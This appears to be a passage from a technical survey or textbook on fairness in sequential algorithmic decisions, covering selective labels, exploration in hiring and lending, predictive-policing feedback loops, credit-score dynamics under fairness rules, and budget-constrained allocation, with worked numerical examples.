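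Selective labels affect this study too. The firm never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose, so their hiring rates are estimates. Li and colleagues calculated them by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the algorithms' choices. This works only if the recruiters saw nothing important that was missing from the data, which is plausible because they never met the applicants at this stage.

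As a check, the researchers used the firm's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient screeners to study those who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. Among these marginal applicants, the firm hired 8.5 per cent of those with high UCB scores and 6.3 per cent of those with low scores. This difference is much smaller than the table suggests and is within the margin of error. The clearest result was that 4.5 per cent of the marginal applicants to whom supervised learning gave high scores were Black or Hispanic, against 13.9 per cent of those to whom it gave low scores. The evidence that supervised learning would have narrowed access is therefore stronger than the evidence that exploration would have raised quality.

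The 24.3 per cent figure may also overstate what would happen in live use. Li and colleagues could update the algorithm only with applicants it chose whom the firm had also interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five of them, it learned only from those five. Its uncertainty about unusual applicants, and so the bonus it gave them, shrank more slowly than it would have in live use. During the 16 months of the test, neither algorithm showed signs of learning.

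Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants during 2018. UCB detected the change quickly. Supervised learning took much longer because it selected so few Black applicants that it had little data showing the change. When the simulated quality of a minority group fell instead, UCB sharply reduced the number it selected, so an exploration bonus gives a group a chance to show its quality but doesn't guarantee it a lasting share of selections.

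### Randomised decisions

A bonus is only as good as its estimate of uncertainty, and random decisions offer a firmer guarantee. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) first show how much damage a strict initial policy can do. They simulate a new bank that sees applicants' FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, but does not know how often people with each score repay. The bank needs 70 per cent of its loans repaid. It first lends only to applicants above a chosen score, fits a model to the results, and then approves everyone whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.7.

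When the bank's initial cutoff score was 650 or higher, the model it learned was nearly useless for making a profit. More data did not help, since all of it came from the safest borrowers. These policies satisfied demographic parity, so an auditor who checked only selection rates would have approved them. Lower initial cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

Kilbertus and colleagues then prove that some learners can never recover. Many standard methods change their decisions only when they find errors in their data. A lender that approves only very safe applicants may see no defaults, and therefore no errors, so it keeps its cutoff where it is even if it is turning away people who would repay.

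Their solution is an exploring policy, one that gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Suppose a bank approves everyone above its cutoff and a random tenth of those below it. Each borrower from below the cutoff then counts ten times in the bank's calculations, to represent the similar people whom it refused. From n applicants decided under the current policy π₀, the bank can estimate the profit per applicant of any other policy π as

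$$\hat{u}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=1}\frac{\pi(x_i)}{\pi_0(x_i)}\,(y_i-c),$$

where π(x) is the probability of approving an applicant with characteristics x, y is 1 for a repayment and 0 for a default, and c is the break-even cutoff. With enough data, this lets the bank come as close as it likes to the best policy. The method has a practical limit: if the bank approves only one in 100 below the cutoff, each of those loans counts 100 times, and a single default can upset the estimate.

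Deciding every case by coin toss would also produce complete data, but Kilbertus and colleagues reject this as too costly or unethical. For lending, they suggest approving everyone who seems likely to repay and randomising only among the rest, so that the lender never turns down a promising applicant just to gather data.

### When police find crime where they look

Selection for a loan or an interview is usually welcome, but when selection is a burden, selective data can harm a group by drawing ever more attention to it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes in the places they patrol, and those crimes enter the records that direct the next patrols.

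They model the process with an urn of coloured balls, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours represents the software's estimate of where crime occurs.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. The records never reveal that the two places are alike. If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Let p be the share of red balls and λ the chance that a patrol finds a crime. New balls then arrive in the ratio

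$$\frac{\text{new balls for A}}{\text{new balls for B}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}.$$

Only the last fraction is needed to measure crime accurately. The factor p/(1−p) reflects where the police have been, and its effect compounds every day. With crime rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the urn model ends up sending practically every patrol to B. Ensign and colleagues hold that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give B about 52 per cent.

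They correct this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in B. The chance of adding a red ball becomes p(1−p)λ_A and that of adding a black ball p(1−p)λ_B, so the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates. The correction changes only the data that goes into the software.

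Ensign and colleagues tested this with figures on drug crime in Oakland, California. They took the two areas with the most recorded incidents and used estimates of actual drug use to work out that 56.7 per cent of patrols should go to the first. The uncorrected urn sent all of them there, while the corrected urn approached the right share. They also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial system. Its allocation of patrols varied widely from run to run until they applied the correction, which kept it around the right figure, though still noisy.

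Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on patrols. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula allocates about 60 per cent of patrols to the first Oakland area, only a few points too many. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences that police discover, such as drug possession. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record an offence in one neighbourhood and overlook the same behaviour in another, discarding records in proportion to patrols will not remove that bias.

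### Measuring a gap with half the results missing

Selective labels also mislead people checking whether a policy is fair. An auditor who checks equal opportunity only among approved borrowers will always find no gap between groups, because everyone in that sample who would repay has received a loan.

In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated a lending market in which three fairness algorithms measured the gap in equal opportunity only among approved borrowers. The true gaps were between 30 and 41 percentage points, compared with 38 for an algorithm that maximised reward alone.

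One can fill in the missing results with predictions, but the predictions bring errors of their own. For the share of each group that would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1\varepsilon_1 - r_0\varepsilon_0),$$

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error of the predictions for those refused. Suppose the lender refuses half of a group and underestimates their repayment rate by eight points. The whole group then looks four points worse than it is. A group with many refusals needs better predictions than the others, and it is the group for which the lender has the fewest results to learn from.

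Valdrighi and colleagues' own algorithm takes these errors into account and favours approvals that make the predictions more reliable. It reduced the true gap to five points or less, but earned about 60 per cent less than the reward-maximiser. Their guarantee also requires that everyone the lender might refuse had some chance of approval at an earlier stage, so a lender that has never explored cannot be sure of measuring or closing the gap.

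### A fairness rule for the learning period

People who apply while an agent is still learning are affected by its mistakes. Jabbari and colleagues (2017) warn that if unfairness is excused during this period, these applicants could be badly mistreated, especially if learning takes a long time or never ends. Their rule allows an algorithm to favour an action only for its higher long-term reward, and they therefore require the rule to hold with high probability at every decision, including those made during learning.

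The lender with the false estimate of 0.80 breaks this rule, because it favours refusal when lending would be worth more. An algorithm with an exploration bonus can also break it, by favouring an uncertain option that turns out to be worse. Until the algorithm has enough evidence to tell which options are better, the rule generally requires it to choose among all of them with equal probability.

An optimal policy can satisfy the rule, but learning one may take an extremely long time. The proof uses a chain of n states. In each state the agent can go right, to the next state, or left, back to the first. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Going right is better if the last state gives 1, but if it gives 0.5, both actions are equally good and the rule forbids the agent from favouring either.

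The agent cannot tell which case it is in until it reaches the end, so at every step it must choose between its two actions with equal probability. With n states, it reaches the end only after going right n − 1 times in a row. For 21 states, this takes about 2.1 million moves on average, and each extra state doubles that number. An agent allowed to favour going right would arrive in 20 moves. With k actions in each state, the time grows in proportion to kⁿ, whereas for ordinary learning algorithms it grows only polynomially in n.

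The chain is a worst case. It proves that no algorithm that follows the rule can guarantee fast learning in every environment, but learning in a particular credit market could be much faster.

Jabbari and colleagues considered two ways of relaxing the rule. The first lets the algorithm favour a worse action by a small margin of probability, but the time remains exponential in n. The second does help. It forbids favouring an action only when its long-term reward is lower by more than some amount α. Far from the end of the chain, discounting makes the last state's reward nearly irrelevant, so both actions count as almost equal and the agent can head straight for the end. It has to choose between them by coin toss only near the end.

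Their algorithm for this relaxed rule, Fair-E³, chooses actions at random in each state until it has enough data about that state. It then rules out every action that falls more than α short of the best, and uses the rest either to collect reward or to reach states where it still needs data. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but includes the factor k^(1/(1−γ)), where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. With two actions, that factor is 1,024 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable, so even the relaxed rule may take too long to learn under when the decision-maker gives heavy weight to future rewards.

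The rule also permits some choices that people would call discrimination. It forbids the algorithm from favouring the worse option but doesn't require it to favour the better one. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that this permits "conditional discrimination". Suppose an employer repeatedly chooses between one applicant from group A and one from group B, and each is the better choice half the time. The employer could hire the applicant from A whenever that applicant is better, and toss a coin whenever the applicant from B is better. Group A would then get 75 per cent of the jobs without the employer ever breaking the rule.

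### Who bears the cost of exploring?

An exploration bonus rests on a different idea of what a decision-maker owes to someone about whom it knows little. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that members of a minority should not pay for a lender's uncertainty, particularly when past exclusion is the reason for it. They set out six kinds of uncertainty, ranging from doubt about which existing inequalities to correct to the missing results of refused applicants. One of the remedies they describe is to approve a loan when

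$$\hat{p} + \Delta > \text{cutoff},$$

where p̂ is the estimated probability of repayment and Δ is the margin of uncertainty around it. Take two applicants with estimates of 0.80 and a cutoff of 0.833. If the margin is 0.02 for one and 0.06 for the other, the lender refuses the applicant it knows well and approves the one it knows less about.

Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because it favours applicants the lender is more uncertain about, not members of a particular group. A refused applicant might still object that, as far as anyone can tell, they are as likely to repay as the less familiar applicant who got the loan. Under the single-cutoff view, the lender should treat the two alike. The best answer is that lending to the less familiar applicant also produces information that will help similar people later. That justifies the policy as a whole, but it may not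 satisfy the applicant who was refused.

Their simulations offer only weak support for exploration. Over ten quarters of simulated lending, the methods that explored performed much like one another and like a simple baseline. A different method, which also assigned a value to the results of refused loans, reduced the gaps between groups with little loss of profit when the data contained certain biases. But the printed training formula counts refusing a likely repayer as a gain, while the paper's definition of utility counts it as a loss, so it is hard to say what produced the improvement.

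In lending, exploration costs the lender money and harms the borrowers who default. If the true repayment rate is 0.80, 20 of every 100 trial borrowers will be left with a debt they cannot repay. In hiring, where the number of interviews is fixed, each interview used for exploration is one that another applicant does not get. In Li and colleagues' study, the Asian share of interviews fell from 57 per cent under the recruiters to 43 per cent under UCB, partly because being Asian was so common among applicants that it earned little bonus. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, the Asian share rose to 63 per cent, while the white share fell from 33 to 23 per cent and the Black and Hispanic share from 24 to 14 per cent. The designer's choice of which characteristics count as unusual therefore determines who gains and who loses from exploration.

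Courts and police face harder choices. A court that releases some defendants at random to learn whether they reoffend exposes the public to risk, and a police force that explores must patrol places where it has no particular reason to expect crime. Kilbertus and colleagues caution that "not all exploring policies may be (equally) acceptable to society." Lee and colleagues add that random decisions can treat two similar people differently, which may conflict with anti-discrimination law. They also note that the randomised policies in Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments took 50 rounds to overtake the deterministic one. An institution that makes few decisions, or reviews its policy once a year, might never see the benefit.

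Even where exploration is harmless and profitable overall, a single lender may do too little of it. When a borrower repays a trial loan, competing lenders can see the repayment on the borrower's credit record and offer the next loan without having paid for the trial. If a lender expects to make only half of the later loans, it needs twice as many future applicants to justify the same experiment. Lenders could share the cost of trial loans, or a government could guarantee some of them, so that exploring no longer depends on what one lender can recover.

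## How do today's decisions change the gap between groups tomorrow?

Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it, so this year's lending decisions help determine who qualifies next year. This can widen the gap between groups even if the lender knows everyone's risk exactly.

### One round of lending

In the three-score example, the lender gains 10 on a repaid loan, loses 50 on a default, and approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.833. Suppose that a repayment also raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The expected change for a borrower who repays with probability q is

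$$\Delta(q) = 75q - 150(1-q) = 225q - 150,$$

so borrowers gain on average if q is above 2/3.

| Score | Chance of repayment | Expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | −8 | +7.5 |
| Middle | 0.85 | +1 | +41.25 |
| High | 0.95 | +7 | +63.75 |

The lender approves the middle and high scorers. Middle scorers make up 30 per cent of each group, while high scorers make up 20 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. A's mean score rises by 0.30 × 41.25 + 0.20 × 63.75 = 25.1 points and B's by 44.3, so the gap between them grows by 19.1 points in a single round.

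The low scorers fall between the two cutoffs. A loan would raise their scores slightly on average, though 30 in every 100 would default and lose 150 points. The lender refuses them because it would lose an average of 8 per loan.

A smaller gap does not always mean the disadvantaged group is better off. If the lender approved everyone, A's mean would rise by 28.9 points, but the gap would still grow by 16.9. If it instead refused all of B's middle scorers, the gap would grow by only 6.8 points, but A would gain nothing from the change and B would lose 12.4 points.

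### The outcome curve

To separate a group's progress from the gap, Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's mean score against its selection rate, assuming that the lender approves the highest scorers first. They call this the outcome curve. For a group in which a share π(x) has score x, and the lender approves a fraction τ(x) of those people, the height of the curve is

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

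The slope at any point is the expected change for the next person in line. The curve therefore rises while that person's chance of repaying is above 2/3 and falls once it drops below that.

Group A's curve never falls, because even its low scorers gain on average. The curve would rise and then fall if low scorers repaid only 25 per cent of the time, because a loan would then lower their scores by 93.75 points on average. A's mean score would rise by 12.75 points if the lender approved 20 per cent of the group, and by 25.1 points if it approved 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, additional loans would go to low scorers, so the gain would shrink, reaching zero at a selection rate of about 77 per cent.

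Liu and colleagues say that a policy does active harm if it lowers a group's mean score, and relative harm if it leaves the mean lower than profit maximisation would. In the altered example, a profit-maximising lender approves half of group A. Approving 60 per cent does relative harm, since the mean rises by only 15.8 points, and approving 80 per cent does active harm, since the mean falls by 3 points. Approving only 20 per cent also does relative harm, because the lender lends too little.

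### Why profit maximisation does not lower the mean

Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never does active harm if every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. Such a lender stops at or before the peak of the outcome curve. The condition holds in the example because a default costs the lender five times what a repayment earns, but lowers the borrower's score by only twice as much as a repayment raises it. Liu and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for banks, which can lose the whole amount lent but gain only the interest.

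The guarantee covers a group's average, so some borrowers can still default and end up worse off. The gap between groups can also widen, as it did between A and B. The guarantee also assumes that refusals do no harm. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can slightly lower a credit score, but they treat the effect as small compared with that of a default. In Wen and colleagues' model, refusal can make an applicant poorer, so a group with many refusals could decline even if every loan helped its borrower.

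The assumption can fail when interest rates are high. If a repaid loan earns the lender 30 instead of 10, the lender's cutoff falls to a 0.625 chance of repayment. Lending to a borrower with a 0.65 chance then brings an expected profit of 2, but the borrower's score falls by 3.75 points on average. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) use the term "extractive candidates" for people whose scores can decline while the lender profits.

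### How fairness rules can lend too much or too little

Under demographic parity, a profit-maximising lender equalises selection rates in the cheaper way, as the original three-score example showed. If the disadvantaged group is small, even large losses per loan to that group add up to a small total, so the lender may lend to it far beyond the peak of the outcome curve.

In the altered example, lending to one of group A's low scorers costs the lender 35, while refusing one of B's middle scorers costs it 1. If A makes up less than 1/36 of applicants, the lender will meet demographic parity by approving 80 per cent of each group. A's mean score then falls by 3 points, whereas it would have risen by 25.1 without the parity rule.

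Equal opportunity can lead to even more lending. To approve the same share of future repayers in group A as in group B, the lender would have to approve about 85 per cent of group A, because few of the extra low scorers it approves will repay. A's mean score would then fall by 8 points. The lender would choose this only if A were even smaller, making up about one in 90 applicants.

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose that 40 per cent of group A repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.10, while half of group B repay with probability 0.90 and half with probability 0.80. The lender approves 40 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. Yet it approves 86 per cent of the people in A who would repay and only 53 per cent of those in B, because most of A's good borrowers are easy to recognise.

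To equalise these rates, the lender can either refuse some of A's best applicants or lend to B's weaker half at a loss. If A makes up 20 per cent of applicants, refusing is cheaper, and A's selection rate falls from 40 to about 25 per cent. Demographic parity would not lower A's selection rate, since Liu and colleagues prove that the group with the lower selection rate never receives fewer loans under demographic parity than under profit maximisation.

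Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity does harm and equal opportunity helps, and others where the reverse is true, so neither rule is safer in general. They also found conditions under which both rules improve on profit maximisation, because the lender makes loans that raise scores but that it would otherwise refuse.

### A test on credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. The data include how often people with each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. They compared white and Black borrowers, with population shares of 82 and 18 per cent, and assumed, as above, that a repayment raises a score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150.

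In the first scenario, a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns, so the bank profits only from borrowers with more than a 0.8 probability of repaying. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity changed Black borrowers' average score by similar amounts, and neither lowered it. Demographic parity did active harm, because it required so many loans to people unlikely to repay that the group's average score fell.

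When a default cost the bank ten times what a repayment earned, none of the three policies did active harm. The cutoff rose to 0.909, so the bank also approved fewer white applicants, and matching their selection rate required fewer risky loans to Black applicants. A bank this strict also refuses many people whose scores a loan would improve, so a fairness rule can help more of them.

The harm therefore depends on how a bank's losses compare with a borrower's. The scores and repayment rates come from data, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default. If a default instead lowered a score by 300 points, borrowers' scores would rise on average only when their probability of repayment was above 0.8. This is the first bank's cutoff, so loans below it would lower scores on average.

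The case for fairness rules is stronger when the lender underestimates a group. Suppose that the lender in the original three-score example mistakes all of group A's middle scorers for low scorers. It then approves only 20 per cent of the group, which halves the rise in the group's mean score. If a fairness rule forces the lender to approve some apparent low scorers, many of them will really be middle scorers. These loans raise borrowers' scores by 20.2 points on average, instead of the 7.5 points the lender would predict. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that underestimating a group's scores leads to too few loans under both profit maximisation and demographic parity, and so widens the range of cases in which fairness rules help.

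### A hundred rounds

Liu and colleagues follow the population for one round because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues ran the lending model for 100 steps to see how its effects build up. They compared a bank that maximised profit with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity at each step (Srinivasan 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*).

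The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the group that began with worse credit. That group received many more loans over the whole simulation, but more of its members defaulted, and the credit gap ended up wider than under pure profit maximisation. Srinivasan notes that the disadvantaged group did better under equal opportunity if welfare is measured by loans received, but worse if it is measured by credit scores.

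The simulation also showed that equal opportunity at every step does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose the first group has 100 people who would repay in year one and 300 in year two, while the second group has 300 in year one and 100 in year two. In both groups, the lender approves 50 per cent of these people in year one and 90 per cent in year two. Over the two years, it approves 80 per cent of those who would repay in the first group but only 60 per cent in the second. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. It can arise whenever the number of creditworthy people changes at different speeds in different groups.

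Researchers also use simulations of this kind to test training algorithms, as Valdrighi and colleagues did in their work on selective labels.

### Does approval help or discourage?

A decision can change more than a credit score. An approved applicant may gain resources or confidence, or may stop making an effort. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, call the first the "leg-up" effect and the second the "lack of motivation" effect. They study which effect must dominate for a fairness rule to narrow the gap between groups in qualification rate, the share of each group that would succeed if approved.

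Their decision-maker cannot see who is qualified and judges by a feature such as a credit score. It maximises the profit of each round separately. If α is the share of a group that is qualified in round t, the share in the next round is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = g_1\,\alpha_t + g_0\,(1-\alpha_t),$$

where g₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both chances depend on how many people the decision-maker approves. If they stay constant, the share settles at g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀).

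Suppose that approval helps people stay or become qualified. Qualified people stay qualified with probability 0.9 if approved and 0.7 if refused. Unqualified people become qualified with probability 0.5 if approved and 0.3 if refused. A strict policy approves 60 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people, while a lenient one approves 80 and 30 per cent. The table shows where the share of qualified people settles under each policy, both in this case and when approval discourages people, which swaps the probabilities for approved and refused people.

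| | Strict policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval helps | 64% | 72% |
| Approval discourages | 69% | 63% |

Greater leniency towards a disadvantaged group narrows the gap if approval helps its members and widens it if approval discourages them. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for groups that respond differently to decisions, but whose qualified members look alike to the decision-maker, as do their unqualified members. If approval helps both the qualified and the unqualified, demographic parity and equal opportunity each narrow the gap or leave it unchanged. If approval discourages both, each rule widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case.

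The results differ when both groups respond alike but the feature is biased. Zhang and colleagues consider a test on which qualified people in both groups score alike, but unqualified people in one group score lower than those in the other. If approval helps and a success is worth enough to the decision-maker, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may reverse it so that the other group is disadvantaged. If the two groups would have ended up equally qualified without a fairness rule, either rule creates a gap between them when their features differ.

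These theorems do not cover the kind of lending that Liu and colleagues describe, in which approval helps people who repay and harms people who default. Zhang and colleagues warn that slight changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion in such mixed cases.

In their own credit experiment, they assumed that approval helps everyone. They estimated score distributions for Black and white borrowers from real credit data and simulated how each group responded to decisions. Demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, and in some settings equal opportunity widened the gap.

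In another experiment, on reoffending data, some simulations never settled. When detention reduced later offending, fewer people were then detained, and offending rose again. Under the policy that was optimal without a fairness rule, this cycle appeared in 29 per cent of the settings in which detention had that effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities behind all these results are extremely hard to measure in practice.

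If two groups respond very differently to decisions, no choice of cutoffs can make them equally qualified in the long run. Support such as training can change how a group responds. In the model, raising any of the four probabilities of staying or becoming qualified always raises the share of qualified people.

### A circle that only demographic parity breaks

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about demographic parity. In their model, an institution fills a fixed number of places with the highest scorers, who are by definition the people who will succeed. Its decisions contain no errors, so they satisfy nearly every common fairness criterion. A group's mean score μ then changes according to

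$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\ell)\,\mu_t + \beta\,s_t,$$

where s is the group's selection rate, β is the gain from being selected, and ℓ is the share of its score that the group loses each round.

Their example has 100 people in the protected group, 200 others and 50 places, with ℓ = 0.5 and β = 5. If the groups start with mean scores of 1.5 and 1.8, and scores follow the model's exponential distribution, the selection rates are 13 and 18 per cent. The gap in mean scores grows from 0.30 to 0.41 after one round and to 0.58 after two. It keeps growing until the protected group's mean approaches zero and the other group takes every place. Any initial disadvantage leads to the same result.

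Demographic parity gives both groups a selection rate of 16.7 per cent. Each round, both groups lose half of their previous score and gain the same amount, so the gap halves. Eventually the means are equal, and choosing the best people from each group is the same as choosing the best people overall.

Three assumptions explain why parity works so well here but can do harm in Liu and colleagues' model. The first is that every selection raises the group's score, even when the person fails. While the groups are unequal, parity selects some people outside the top 50, who fail by definition, yet their group gains as much as if they had succeeded. In Liu and colleagues' model, a default lowers a person's score by 150 points. Failure has no such penalty here, so selecting too leniently can never lower a group's mean.

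The second is the fixed number of places, so when one group improves, it takes places from the other. A lender with enough money can approve everyone above its cutoff, so group A loses no loans when group B's scores rise.

The third is that a group's score decays unless selections replace what it loses. In the three-score example, by contrast, refused applicants keep their scores, so group A falls behind B without declining. Paaßen and colleagues say their model is not necessarily realistic and is meant to show that context can matter. It is a better fit for competition over scarce places that benefit even those who struggle than for consumer credit, where a failed loan leaves a debt.

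### Does a longer horizon help?

The decision-makers in all these models maximise the profit or accuracy of the current round and ignore how their decisions will change later applicants. An agent that maximises its long-term return would take those changes into account, which can lead it to favour a disadvantaged group even without a fairness requirement.

Return to the original three-score example, and suppose that a lender can make one loan per round to the same borrower. Each repayment moves the borrower up one level until they reach the top, and the lender stops lending to anyone who defaults. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the borrower's future loans have these values to the lender:

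$$V_{\text{high}} = \frac{7}{1-0.95\gamma} = 48.3, \qquad V_{\text{middle}} = 1 + 0.85\gamma V_{\text{high}} = 37.9,$$

$$V_{\text{low}} = -8 + 0.70\gamma V_{\text{middle}} = 15.9.$$

The first loan to a low scorer loses 8, but it gives the lender a 70 per cent chance of gaining a customer worth 37.9 in the next round. A lender that looks ahead will therefore approve everyone, and the 30-point gap in approval rates between A and B disappears.

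Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, find the same logic in a model of a whole society. A planner offers an opportunity, such as a college place, to a fixed share of each generation. A person with ability a succeeds with probability σa, or σa + τ if they come from an advantaged background. If a disadvantaged person succeeds, their children grow up advantaged. The planner's only goal is to maximise the discounted number of successes over all generations.

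If two candidates have the same chance of success, the planner should choose the disadvantaged one, because their success also improves the next generation's chances. This is still the best choice if the disadvantaged candidate's chance is slightly lower, so the planner sets a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, even though its objective contains no term for equality.

This preference ends at a tipping point. The planner uses a lower threshold only while the disadvantaged share of the population is above

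$$\phi^* = 1 - \frac{\kappa\sigma}{2\tau}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{2\tau\gamma}{1-\gamma}}\right),$$

where κ is the share of people who can receive the opportunity. (If the formula gives a value below zero or above 1 − κ, the tipping point is at that limit.) Once the disadvantaged group has shrunk to φ*, the planner can fill every place with advantaged candidates and offers the opportunity to nobody else.

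Suppose there are places for 20 per cent of the population, and ability and background can each add up to 50 percentage points to the chance of success. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the planner favours the disadvantaged group only while it makes up more than 58 per cent of the population. With γ = 0.5, the figure is 76 per cent. If background adds only 20 points and ability up to 80, a planner with γ = 0.9 keeps favouring the disadvantaged group until nobody is left in it. The planner is thus less willing to correct a large inherited advantage, because the disadvantaged candidates are further behind.

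Jabbari and Wang show that looking ahead can also be profitable in a lending model close to that of Liu and colleagues. They call people "investment candidates" if lending to them loses money now but would raise their scores on average, like the low scorers in the three-score example. They simulated a million people over 100 rounds and compared four policies. The first lent to everyone whose score was expected to rise, the second maximised immediate profit, and the other two limited the gap between the groups' mean scores. The first policy narrowed the gap and earned the most in total.

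They prove that, in a single round, limiting the gap can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the two groups are almost identical. They argue that much of the apparent conflict between fairness and profit comes from looking at too short a period.

The long-run result depends on favourable assumptions. Scores have a ceiling, so the leading group's scores eventually stop rising and the other group can catch up. One of the proofs also requires borrowers to default very rarely, although the simulation worked well without meeting all the proof's conditions. The policy never lends to people whose scores a loan would lower, so if one group has more of these people, the resulting gap will remain.

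### When a profit-seeking lender would not invest

Heidari and Kleinberg's planner benefits from every later success, but a lender benefits only if the borrower comes back, as with trial loans. Suppose one in five borrowers who repay takes the next loan elsewhere. In the calculation above, this is equivalent to lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.72. The first loan to a low scorer is then worth −0.7, so the lender refuses it. The lender will make the loan only if at least about 82 per cent of successful borrowers return.

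The planner also counts gains to the recipients' children, but a lender may never do business with those children. A lender that needs profits this year may be unable to bear the early losses, and Jabbari and Wang's conclusion is conditional on its being able to. A lender with limited funds and enough safe applicants has even less reason to invest in others.

A lender has the strongest reason to invest in people who fall just short of its cutoff. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) explains why, using the example of a borrower exactly at the cutoff, where the lender expects to break even. If the borrower repays and their chance of repaying next time rises from 0.833 to 0.87, the next loan has an expected profit of 2.2. If they default, the lender can refuse them in future and lose nothing more. Lending slightly below the cutoff can therefore increase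 later profits.

A policy that gives some weight to fairness can leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off in the next round than one that maximises immediate profit. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this for a rule that improves the position of the worst-off group without reducing anyone else's approvals. A rule that equalises the groups may cut loans to the advantaged group, and the lender then gains only if its profit from the new borrowers exceeds the profit lost on those loans. Their comparison covers profits after scores have changed and leaves out the profit the lender gave up in the first round.

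The lender can gain even when borrowers do not. With the score changes used here, borrowers benefit on average if the new cutoff stays between 0.667 and 0.833. Below 0.667, the lender may still profit from those who repay while the average new borrower's score falls. An institution judged by its accuracy can also benefit from defaults, because a person with a ruined credit record is easier to classify correctly.

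### People who stop applying

Most of these models assume that refused applicants keep coming back. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff et al.) points out that people may leave a system they consider unfair, and that decisions about some applicants can influence whether others apply.

Approval rates can hide a gap between groups when people stop applying. If all the low scorers in the three-score example stop applying, the lender will approve everyone who remains. The approval rate will then be 100 per cent in both groups, so the lender will satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity among its applicants. But only half of group A will receive loans, compared with 80 per cent of group B, the same shares as before.

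*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) builds this response into a Markov decision process in which a lender's decisions affect both people's wealth and each group's rate of application. According to the paper, direct evidence is scarce because ordinary credit data record what happened under one fixed acceptance rule and don't follow the same people through repeated decisions, so they cannot show how a population would respond to a different rule. A live experiment could show this, but measuring long-term harm would mean deploying rules that the researchers expect to fail, which the paper considers unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. Researchers therefore rely on simulations, in which they have to assume many of the responses they most want to measure.

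## Who is left out when an agent shares out a scarce resource?

An agency with a fixed budget usually has to turn away people it could help, unlike a lender that can afford every profitable loan. To get the most from its money, the agency can rank people by their expected benefit divided by the cost of serving them, then serve them in that order until the money runs out. Computer scientists call this kind of rule greedy because it takes the best remaining option at each step.

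### Benefit per dollar

Suppose a public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, has 100 dollars for rides to court. For each client i, it calculates

$$\rho_i = \frac{P(\text{appears with a ride}) - P(\text{appears without one})}{c_i},$$

where c is the cost of the ride. A ride raises any client's chance of appearing by 10 percentage points, so it adds 0.1 expected appearances. Nearby clients cost 5 dollars each and distant ones 20, which gives 0.02 appearances per dollar for the first and 0.005 for the second. The office therefore buys 20 nearby rides and expects 2.0 additional appearances. One distant ride would add 0.1 appearances but use up the money for four nearby rides, which would have added 0.4.

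If most members of one ethnic group live far from the courthouse, that group will get hardly any rides, even though the formula doesn't include ethnicity.

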